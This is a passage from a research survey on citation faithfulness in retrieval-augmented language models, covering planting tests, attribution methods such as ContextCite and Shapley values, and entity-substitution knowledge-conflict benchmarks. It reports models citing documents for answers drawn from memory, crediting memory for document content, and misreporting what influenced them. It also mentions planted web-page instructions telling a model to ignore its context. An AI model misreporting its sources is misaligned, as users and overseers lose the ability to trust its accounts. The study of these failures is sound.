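The table gives attributable rates. Nearly all of the raw effect remained after the subtraction, so planting affects citations. The low rates on RAGTruth may have to do with its web text or its longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell which.

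The control made a much bigger difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the model had cited them, so its citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, it cited the passages 79% to 90% of the time, counting any citation, so that high rate is not evidence that planting increased citations. When they counted only citations on the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the same statement, so citations on other sentences do not explain their 55%.

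Khan and Bhuyan also kept the answers in which the planted words did not reappear. In runs with nothing planted, the same four words reappeared 60% to 74% of the time because the model tended to repeat itself, so their reappearance is not evidence that planting them had any effect.

The citation format may also partly explain the lower rates. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement and could add the planted one to its list, whereas Qwen had to replace its original citation. Replacing a good source with a bad one is a worse error and should be rarer. The models and scoring rules also differed, so the two sets of rates are hard to compare.

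Khan and Bhuyan summarise their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. This figure has the same problem as the 57%, because the model cited other passages for these sentences until words were planted. A planted passage can also come close to real support. In their example, "Heath Ledger plays the" was added to the end of a text about the Joker. They acknowledge that citing such a passage could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages, and they did not check the cases by hand. Appending four unrelated words would have been another useful control, since any odd text at the end of a passage might attract citations.

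### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan ran the reproduction mainly to find out whether a popular training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, makes citations more faithful. In this method, a model practises on questions and receives a reward when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. They tested three search agents that other groups had trained this way, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, and compared each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from.

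None of the agents improved measurably. With planting in relevant but uncited passages, Search-R1's attributable rate differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across the datasets, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. None of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points with 80% probability, so a big improvement is unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

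The likely reason is that the reward ignores citations, so an agent isn't penalized for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right. However, the agents had been trained to search repeatedly, and in this test they received five fixed passages and had to answer immediately. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The comparison also lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning itself made R-Search worse.

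Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would probably teach the model to read a passage more carefully before citing it, but it wouldn't teach the model to take its answers from the passages. A model that answers from memory and then picks a passage that truly supports the answer would never be penalised.

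### Answers that no passage contains

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct method to identify answers that came from memory. They took a fact, such as a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original date, it almost certainly came from memory, because the passages no longer contained it.

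Across six open models with up to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory by this test. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that followed the passages. Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage for all 35 of its claims from memory, but none of the cited passages contained the date or other value it gave.

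These models are about as likely to cite a source for an answer from memory as for one from a document. The sample of answers from memory is small, at most 70 per model, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The false citations are easy to detect in this experiment because the edited passages contradict the answers, but with unedited passages, such citations would look correct.

Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory. They attribute this to models picking citations that agree with what they remember. That explanation works for unedited passages, but here the cited passages no longer contained the values in the claims, so a competent support check should have rejected them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the entailment model instead gave claims from memory a higher average score than claims that followed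 the passages, 0.329 against 0.214. The result therefore seems to show mainly that entailment models miss changed dates and numbers.

### Two sources for the same fact

Citations can also change when the evidence stays the same. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied which page a model cites when two web pages support the same fact. They recorded GPT-5.4 researching 129 everyday questions and picked out 113 pairs of pages, each pair from a single search. A human reviewer later confirmed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of the pairs. The researchers replayed the sessions, changing one page's layout or the order of the two pages, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again.

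To test the effect of layout, a language model rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84). The other page in the pair lost almost none, and the total number of citations didn't grow. In one pair, both pages came from the US State Department and gave the rule about six months' passport validity. The rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four with headings and lists.

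The evidence is less clear on whether layout affects a page's chance of being cited at all. The share of pages with at least one citation rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval, from −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the words identical and only put each sentence on its own line, the chance of citation rose across the full set of pairs but fell when they repeated the test on a subset.

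The order of the pages affected citations less than the raw citation rates suggest. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But swapping the two pages in a pair changed the citation rate by only 7.9 percentage points, and by 0.0 points in a separate set of 56 pairs. Most of the original gap is probably because search engines put better pages first.

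The layout effect doesn't prove that any citation was unfaithful, because GPT-5.4 may have drawn more on the page that was easier to read. A later check found that the answers stated the shared facts about equally often with either layout, so layout seems to have changed the citations more than the content. But either page could have supplied those facts, so the check doesn't show which one the model used. Selvam and Ghosh claim only to measure visible credit.

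When they regenerated answers with nothing changed, the decision whether to cite the page flipped in 15% of cases. Such random variation could also affect the planting test. Khan and Bhuyan avoided it by always taking the most probable token. Wallat and colleagues had no reruns without planted words, so any such variation in Command R+ could have added to their 57%.

### Citing memory as a source

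If models answer partly from memory, one remedy is to let them mark this, as Wallat and colleagues propose with their "model memory" label. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a task around a similar idea. Each reference is either a word-for-word extract from a retrieved document or a short passage that the model writes from its own knowledge, with a confidence score.

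In their format, called RAEL, the model first reviews the documents and writes down relevant information from its own memory, then lists its references, and then answers. One of their example questions is about the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. According to a retrieved document, the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and the model cites the document for that. None of the documents include the capital, so the model writes its own reference, "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", with a confidence of 0.8.

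Shen and colleagues also trained models to do this. To choose a confidence for each question, they had the model write several passages from memory and calculated the share that contained the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 checked examples. On questions that both the documents and the model's memory could answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 75.9% accurate after training, compared with 62.9% when given only instructions and two examples. The share of its memory references that supported the sentences they were attached to rose from 74.5% to 85.8%.

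Memory references generally scored higher on this measure than extracts from documents, and Shen and colleagues conclude that models cite their internal knowledge more faithfully. But the measure only covers whether a reference supports the sentence that cites it, and a model that writes both can easily make them agree. The model could even take both from a document rather than from memory.

Shen and colleagues found models crediting their memory for answers taken from the documents, which they call plagiarism. On questions that the documents could answer but the model, by their test, could not, 14.3% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's supposed memory references contained the answer when the model was given instructions alone. Training lowered this to 5.4%, but the rate for the 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 11.1% to 10.5%. They chose not to penalise the behaviour, since a well-rewritten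 passage may help the user. For anyone tracing where an answer came from, it is as misleading as a false citation, because it hides a document that the model used.

A memory label is therefore useful only if models can correctly report what their answers depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven frontier models in *Did the Model Use That?*. The user suggested an answer to each question, and the model had to end its response with a line naming what it had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of four runs without the suggestion.

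On a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect reporting scores 1, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller open models on their own responses with the last line corrected, which raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training examples included retrieved passages as well as suggestions. Training on suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of source worse.

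Under their definition, a document is non-influential if the model would have given the same answer without it. Suppose a model trained this way already knows the capital of Germany and is given a document that names Berlin. It should report that it relied on no document, even if it read the answer there. The user would then lose a useful link for checking the answer, unless the system listed supporting documents separately from its report of where the answer came from.

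Researchers only partly understand what such reports depend on inside the model. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether an answer they had just given came from the document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report in their main test. Copying in the internal state from a run with the same question and answer but a different document changed it every time. The models therefore based their reports on information left over from producing the answer, rather than on rereading the document. Afendulev and colleagues could not determine whether this information reflects use of the document or only the availability of a relevant one. If it reflects only availability, a model would report that its answer came from the document even when it came from memory.

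## What can be learned by removing a source?

Models report their own sources unreliably, so researchers also test reliance from the outside. They take a document out of the context and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. For a document d, the *leave-one-out effect* is

effect(d) = log p(answer | question, all documents) − log p(answer | question, all documents except d)

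*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) scores retrieved documents using the log-probability of the answer the model originally wrote. This is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. Suppose the answer "Berlin" has a probability of 0.95 with all the documents and 0.30 without one of them. That document's effect is log(0.95/0.30), or about 1.15 in natural logarithms, so the document made the answer about three times as likely. An effect of zero means that removing the document did not change the answer's probability, and a negative effect means that the document made the answer less likely.

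Deleting a document also shortens the context and moves the other documents, which can change the answer too. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) controls for this by comparing the effect of removing the expected answer from the context with that of removing other text of the same length. Across twelve comparisons, removing the answer lowered the F1 score (word overlap with the expected answer, on a scale of 0 to 100) by 37 to 65 points, while removing other text lowered it by at most 13. Most removal studies lack such a control, so small effects in them may have little to do with what the document states.

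### When a provider returns only text

The formula requires the probability of the original answer in a changed context, but many commercial models return only text. An interface that reports probabilities only for the tokens the model generates isn't enough either, because without the document the model may write a different answer, and the interface then reports that answer's probability.

One substitute is to ask the question many times with and without the document, and count how often the answer appears in each case. Ten or twenty runs of each kind are usually enough to detect a drop from 0.95 to 0.30. For a drop from 0.95 to 0.93, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,100 runs of each kind. The experimenter also needs a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. If the answer never appears without the document, the log ratio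 is infinite, so it is safer to report the difference between the two frequencies.

An option that takes less computation is to generate one new answer without the document and score how similar it is to the original. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried several such scores, including one from an entailment model. Some ranked parts of the input much as log-probabilities did, although the models in that comparison had fewer than a billion weights. Similarity is a risky measure for short factual answers, because "The capital is Berlin" and "The capital is Munich" share most of their words, while a rewording that keeps the meaning may share few.

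### Two documents with the same fact

Leave-one-out effects can be misleading when documents repeat each other. Suppose documents A and B both state that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The answer has a probability of 0.95 with either or both of them and 0.30 with neither. Removing just one has no effect, because the other still states the answer, but removing both lowers the answer's natural log probability by 1.15. Retrieved documents often overlap like this because the search picks them all for being similar to the same question.

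The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Imagine adding the documents to the context one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the change in log-probability when it arrives. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Write v(S) for log p(answer | question, documents S), and P for the documents that arrive before d. Then

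Shapley value of d = average over all orders of [v(P and d) − v(P)]

If A is added first, it gets a credit of 1.15 and B gets 0. If B is added first, the credits are reversed. Each document therefore has a Shapley value of about 0.58, and the two values add up to the joint effect. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the log-probability with all the documents and with none. Documents that contribute equally get equal credit, and a document that never changes the log-probability gets none.

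The Shapley value has these guarantees however the retrieved documents interact, so Nematov and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they write that interaction generally makes the guarantees fail. Interaction does limit how much can be learned from one number per document. A value of 0.58 could belong to a document that always adds 0.58, or to one that adds 1.15 when it is added first and nothing otherwise.

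The equal split also doesn't show which document the model used. Suppose the model takes the answer from A whenever A is present, and from B only when A is missing. The four probabilities and the Shapley values are the same as before, even though the model didn't use B for its original answer.

Exact Shapley values require a probability for every possible subset of documents, or 64 subsets for six documents and 1,024 for ten. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats the exact calculation as practical only for about six documents. Leave-one-out needs one run per document plus one with the full context, but even that takes a lot of computation when the sources are the individual sentences of a long context.

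### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper approach that much later work builds on. It usually treats each sentence of the context as a source and works in three steps:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to remove it, then compute the probability of the original answer. Do this for 32 or more random selections.
2. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present.
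3. Take the weight of each sentence in the linear model as its score.

The model's weights are fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have taken 99.

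Cohen-Wang and colleagues validate the scores with further removals. The *top-k drop* measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls when they remove the k highest-scoring sentences. For the *linear datamodeling score*, they remove random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the remaining sentences as a prediction for each set, and compute the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity, on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset.

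ContextCite also ranked planted instructions, such as a sentence in a web page that tells the model to ignore everything else, as the most influential source in more than 95% of the attacks. This case favours a removal test because the model could seldom have produced an attacker's instruction from memory.

ContextCite handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does, because its coin tosses sometimes remove both copies. In the Berlin example, a linear model fitted to all four combinations gives A and B equal positive weights. But when five documents state the same fact, only about one selection in 32 removes them all. A set of 32 selections has a 36% chance of including no such case, and all five documents then score about zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model may fail when many sources repeat each other. They suggest checking it on a few extra removals, but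 these would often miss the same rare case.

The method can also miss indirect reliance. ContextCite can score one statement at a time, given the text the model wrote before it. If an answer states that a man was born in 1990 and then gives his age, the age follows from the year already in the answer. Removing the document with his birth date therefore barely affects the second statement, although the age ultimately came from that document.

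### Faster and finer estimates

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) makes leave-one-out faster. It reuses the computation for the text before the removed source, which saves about half the work. It can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects. A small model from the same family can compute the probability of the large model's answer. Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster and still identified the most influential sources better than earlier methods did.

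The small model can also be used when the large model's provider returns only text, if a similar open model exists. But small models generally remember fewer facts, so the small one may need a document that the large one could do without. Its scores would then overstate the large model's reliance on that document. Liu and colleagues found that small models' scores correlated highly with those of a 70-billion-weight model on Hotpot QA, a set of questions that require combining documents. This supports using small models for such questions, but it is weaker evidence for questions about well-known facts. It is safer to use the small model only to discard unlikely sources and to score the rest with the large one.

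*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that needs no new removals once it is trained. Attention weights are numbers inside a model that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in components called attention heads. A simple average over all heads predicts the effect of removing text well in some models and badly in others, so AT2 learns how much to count each head. Training takes about 64,000 runs per model, from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those ContextCite produces with many removals.

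*Jevidence* (2026) reports much weaker results for AT2 on models that choose between fixed options instead of writing an answer. On four models with Google's Gemma architecture, AT2 ranked a correct source first in only 28% to 43% of cases. AT2 was designed to score written answers, and here it could use attention from only one position in the prompt, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works for its intended purpose. *Jevidence* also reports a problem with software that "removes" text by blocking attention to it instead of deleting it. Recent Qwen models contain layers without ordinary attention weights, so the blocked text can still affect the output.

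In November 2026, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* presented a randomised algorithm, with a mathematical guarantee, that estimates the leave-one-out effects of all tokens together. The resources it needs depend on the size of the computation and the precision required, so it doesn't need a separate run for each token. But the exact leave-one-out effect is still zero for each of two identical documents, however efficiently it is computed.

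*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) deals with duplicates more directly by estimating how inputs interact. In the Berlin example, these estimates can show that B adds nothing once A is present, which a single score per document can't. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs of language models 20% more faithfully than methods with one score per input.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) has a different goal, to divide payments among the publishers whose pages a search engine uses. It has a language model split the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. For any set of sources, a point is worth the rating of the best source in the set, which makes exact Shapley values quick to compute. The method agreed closely with human judgments of which sources were relevant, and it used less than 6% of the tokens needed for the full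 calculation. It works with any provider because it needs only the question, the sources and the answer.

MaxShapley never removes a source from the model's context, so it measures how well the sources support the answer, not how much the model relies on them. It may still be a reasonable way to pay publishers.

### When memory holds the fact too

Now suppose the model has memorized the capital of Germany well enough to assign "Berlin" a probability of 0.93 with neither document. With either document or both, the probability is 0.95.

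| Measure | Probability without documents: 0.30 | Probability without documents: 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one document | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value of each document | 0.58 | 0.01 |

When two documents both give the answer "Berlin" and the model also remembers it, memory acts as a third copy that the experimenter can't remove. The model may have ignored both documents, or it may have read "Berlin" in one of them but would have recalled the same answer without it. The answer's probabilities with and without the documents are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only those probabilities can't distinguish a source the model ignored from one it read but didn't need. In the second case the model did rely on the document, because a different statement there could have changed the answer. A removal effect near zero is therefore weak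 evidence against reliance.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that when a model answers from memory, ContextCite will attribute the answer to no part of the context. They also warn that a source can support a statement and still score low if the model already knows the fact. Low scores could therefore mean either that the model answered from memory or that it copied an answer it already knew from a document.

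Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by adding knowledge to the models' memory. They fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and asked multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages, three from that collection and three from texts the models had not been trained on. They scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT and two related methods before and after fine-tuning.

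For the three methods that use the probability of the answer, scores generally fell after the models learned the material. The ranking of the passages also changed, with agreement between the rankings before and after of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Fine-tuning can alter a model in other ways, so a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

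Trinh and colleagues also tried to infer from the scores which passages came from the training collection. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This tests reliance only indirectly, because the study used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. The model may therefore have needed the unfamiliar passages as little as the familiar ones. Knowing that a passage was in the training data also doesn't show whether the model read the answer from the passage or recalled it.

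Their criticism of the standard validation is more convincing. ContextCite's linear datamodeling scores were high in their own tests, between 0.77 and 0.97. But both that score and the top-k drop only measure whether a method predicts the effects of removing sources. If the model read a document but didn't need it, a method that gives the document a low score has correctly predicted the effect of removing it, so neither measure penalizes the method.

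### "In RAG We Trust?"

Memory hides a document's effect only if the model falls back on memory when the document is removed, which can depend on the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) mainly examines tampered passages but includes three relevant conditions without tampering. In each, a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered simple factual questions over 147 runs.

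| Context | Instruction | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | Answer only from the context | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | Answer only from the context | 0% | 100% |
| None (closed-book) | Answer from your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

The model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with the retrieved ones. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. Fasolino concludes that retrieval can lower accuracy on facts a model has already memorized.

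However, the closed-book condition is not a matched control, because it changes the instruction as well as removing the passages. The model had to decline when its passages didn't contain the answer, but was free to use its memory when it had no passages. Fasolino acknowledges the mismatch but holds that it doesn't affect the direction of the result. It could, because the six-point gap amounts to nine runs, and the model declined to answer in 18 runs with the retrieved passages. If it had been allowed to use its memory in those 18 runs and had answered more than half correctly, retrieval would have come out ahead. The sample is also small, since the 147 runs covered only 37 distinct questions.

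A matched comparison would change only the passages and keep the instruction the same, such as "use the passages if they help, and otherwise answer from your own knowledge". Repeating the comparison with the stricter instruction would show the separate effect of the instruction.

The conditions with retrieved and irrelevant passages did share an instruction, so the fall from 77.6% to 0% is a fairer comparison. It is also the reverse of the Berlin case, because a removal test would show that the retrieved passages had a very large effect even though the model could answer most of the questions from memory. Other models may follow such an instruction less strictly. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested sometimes gave a remembered value even when the passages contained a different one.

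Fasolino infers that the context replaces the model's memory rather than competing with it. The accuracy figures would also fit a model that answers only when the passages cover the question but recalls the answer from training. Under either explanation, the model would decline every time it was given irrelevant passages, so deciding between them requires changing the content of the relevant passages.

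## What can be learned by changing what a source says?

Editing a document can show whether a model used it for a fact that the model also remembers, which removing the document can't, because after the edit the document and the model's memory support different answers. If an experimenter makes every document name Munich instead of Berlin as the capital of Germany, a model that relies on the documents will answer "Munich", while one that relies on memory will still answer "Berlin". The wrong answer that the edit supports, here Munich, is called the *foil*.

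Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, argue that only such a contradiction can separate following the context from merely agreeing with it. Editing also helps separate the model's errors from the retriever's. On an ordinary benchmark, a wrong answer may mean that the retriever found a poor passage or that the model ignored a good one. *FIDES* (2026), which tests a way of making models follow their documents, changes only one fact in the retrieved passage, so any drop in accuracy should come from the model.

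If a model names Munich as Germany's capital after reading documents edited to say so, that is good evidence that it relied on them, because it would almost never give that answer otherwise. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model relied on memory, because the edit may have been too implausible to change the model's answer.

### Entity substitution

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned the idea into an automatic procedure called *entity substitution*. Their software works in three steps:

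1. Find questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location.
2. Pick a replacement, usually another answer of the same type from the same dataset.
3. Replace every mention of the original answer in the passage.

One test question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. Software changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the source's sentence about the declaration of war, and the model still answered "Germany".

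They then took the questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage and counted how often it now gave the original answer, the substituted answer or something else. From the first two counts they calculated the *memorisation ratio*:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Their main model was a version of Google's T5 that they had trained on Natural Questions. At best, it gave the substituted answer in little more than half of cases, and its memorisation ratio on its own training questions was 29.5%. Adding edited passages to the training data lowered this ratio to 2.6%. These figures are mainly of historical interest because current models are so different, but researchers still use both the procedure and the ratio.

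### Three scores from one dataset

Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly closed-book, and the passage for each question is then edited to support a different answer, the foil. When given the edited passages, the model adopts the foil for 110 questions, keeps its original answer for 40 and does neither for 50.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foil adoption | 110 / 200 | 55% |
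| Retention of the original answer | 40 / 200 | 20% |
| Memorisation ratio | 40 / (40 + 110) | 27% |

The model answered from memory at most 20% of the time, but a reader who sees only the foil adoption of 55% might assume that it did so 45% of the time. Retention of 20% is also ambiguous on its own, since the model could have followed its documents in the other 80% of cases or merely been confused by the edits.

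The memorisation ratio leaves out the 50 remaining answers. A model that adopted the foil 11 times, kept the original answer 4 times and declined to answer 185 times would also have a ratio of 27%. The ratio is useful for comparing how often the model follows memory or the passage when it follows one of them, but it should be reported with the number of questions it covers.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the answers that matched neither option. In nearly half, the model had made up an answer that wasn't in the passage. For example, when the edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". But 20% were shortened or reworded versions of the original or substituted answer, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", which the strict text matching had missed. If the 50 answers in the example were similar, about 10 would belong in the other two groups.

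Refusals can make up most of this group. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small open models one edited passage among four that did not contain the answer, and told them to decline if the context was insufficient. The models answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 3% gave the correct name and 63% gave the planted one, so foil adoption was only about 26% when measured over all questions. The memorisation ratio is less than 5%, which suggests that the models almost always follow their passages, although they declined most of the questions.

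The choice of questions also affects the scores. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that the model could answer from the unedited passage, which shows that it could read the passage but not that it remembered the fact. If the model never knew the fact, it can't give the original answer from memory, so including such questions lowers the memorisation ratio. A closed-book filter keeps only questions that the model can answer without the passage. This doesn't show that the model can find the answer in the passage, so a careful test would apply both filters.

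### What a sound edit requires

All of these scores assume that the edited passage clearly supports the foil. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, had people check their edits against four requirements:

- The passage supports the foil as the answer to the question.
- It still describes the relation that the question asks about. If the question is where an institute was founded, the passage must still be about where it was founded.
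- It reads fluently.
- It contains no trace of the original answer.

Replacing one name with another often makes a passage inconsistent. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe a passage about the founding of Victoria's Secret in which the swap changed the founder's name from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham but left his wife as Gaye Raymond. They found mismatches of this kind in 27.5% of the passages with swapped names. A swap can also pick another name for the same person, such as Mark Twain for Samuel Clemens, which leaves the passage's meaning unchanged.

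The last requirement applies to the whole context. If another retrieved document still states the original answer, a model that gives that answer may have taken it from that document. Setiawan therefore surrounded each edited passage with passages that did not contain the answer.

Sound edits are not always possible. Setiawan's software could cleanly edit only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. Of 200 sampled edits that the software had accepted, 87% read fluently or were borderline.

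Flawed edits also limit how often a model can adopt the foil. People asked by Longpre and colleagues to find the answer in a passage picked the substituted name 82% of the time when the passage had been edited, and the expected answer 91% of the time when it had not. A model that relied entirely on the passages and read them as well as these people did would therefore adopt the foil only about 82% of the time.

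### Automatic checks

*Faithfulness-QA* shows how much can go wrong when software does all the checking. It contains 99,094 edited passages, intended mainly for training models to follow their context and secondarily for testing them. An AI agent developed the pipeline and drafted the paper under human supervision. The pipeline finds the name, date or number that matches the answer and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953 entries.

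Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages in a random sample passed four automatic checks, which confirmed that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was still reasonable. The checks did not test whether the passage made sense or supported the new answer. The sample came only from the half of the collection based on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, so it included nothing from the half based on the quiz questions of TriviaQA.

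Two of the three examples in the paper are from the TriviaQA half, and both have faults. In one, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage also mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Ju and colleagues acknowledge that such edits are implausible. The other example has a more serious fault. The question is which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency, and the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the Maldives still appears in the edited passage as printed. The software may have matched the answer to a longer form of the country's name and replaced only that form.

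In a test, a model that read this passage correctly would answer "Maldives" and be scored as relying on memory. In training, the same example would reward the model for an answer that the passage contradicts. Nobody has counted how many of the passages have this fault, and Ju and colleagues did not test or train any models on them.

### How a clumsy edit can look like stubborn memory

Early tests with edited sources suggested that language models tend to answer from memory even when a source contradicts it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attributed much of this to the edits themselves. In one of their examples, swapping in "London" produced the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." When asked for the capital of the United States, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

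A memorisation ratio counts this as the model relying on memory over the passage. But the passage mentions the United States and the Washington Monument, so a careful reader might conclude from the text alone that "London" is an error. The model may have relied on the passage more than one that just copied "London".

Xie and colleagues used complete passages instead of word swaps. They had each model answer a question without sources, chose a contradictory answer, and had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting it. They used an entailment model to confirm that the passage supported the new answer. They also dropped questions on which the model changed its original answer after being shown its own explanation for it, since that answer was evidently not stable. When these passages were the only evidence, the models readily switched from their remembered answers to the new ones.

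Hong and colleagues found a similar difference when a model received several documents at once. With unedited documents, GPT-3.5 answered 50.4% of a sample of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 22.7% when 35% of the documents contained swapped names, and to 16.0% when GPT-4 had rewritten the same share.

Rewriting a passage can make it more persuasive as well as more coherent. One of Xie and colleagues' passages gives the capital of the Kingdom of France as Néma, and adds that the official government website lists Néma as the capital and that the royal palace is there. If a model follows this passage, the reason may be the invented evidence rather than the coherence. This is less of a concern for Hong and colleagues' result, since about 69% of GPT-4's edits were only local changes or well-matched swaps.

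The best edit for measuring reliance therefore changes a single fact and only those other details that would reveal the change. In the Victoria's Secret passage, that would mean renaming the wife as well as the founder.

### RAG-Stress

Zhou and colleagues edited single assertions in this way and tested fifteen systems. Seven are large models accessed through a provider's API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and four are search agents trained with reinforcement learning, including Search-R1. The agents could not search during the test, so all systems answered from prepared passages. The questions came from two quiz datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA, and from HotpotQA.

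The test has four steps:

1. The system answers each question without documents, and only the questions it answers correctly count towards the score.
2. The experimenters edit one assertion in a supporting passage so that it supports a foil of the same type as the correct answer.
3. They place the sentence containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end of that passage.
4. The system answers again under one of two instructions. The *strict* instruction tells it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth and to answer even if they appear mistaken. The *soft* instruction tells it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts.

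In one case, Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" closed-book, but the edited passage supported "Uncharted". The model kept its answer under the soft instruction and switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

Write K for the set of questions that a system answered correctly closed-book. The *misleading rate* for a given instruction and position is

MR = (1 / |K|) · Σ_{q in K} 1[the answer to q matches the foil and not the correct answer]

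where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. This is the foil adoption of the earlier example, so that model's misleading rate would be 55%. An answer that names both the foil and the correct answer does not count as misled.

The table gives the average rates for each group of systems, with the three positions combined.

| Systems | TriviaQA strict | TriviaQA soft | HotpotQA strict | HotpotQA soft | SearchQA strict | SearchQA soft |
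|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | 22% | 10% | 26% | 12% | 19% | 9% |
| Open models | 37% | 25% | 43% | 25% | 35% | 23% |
| Search agents | 48% | 38% | 50% | 40% | 46% | 35% |

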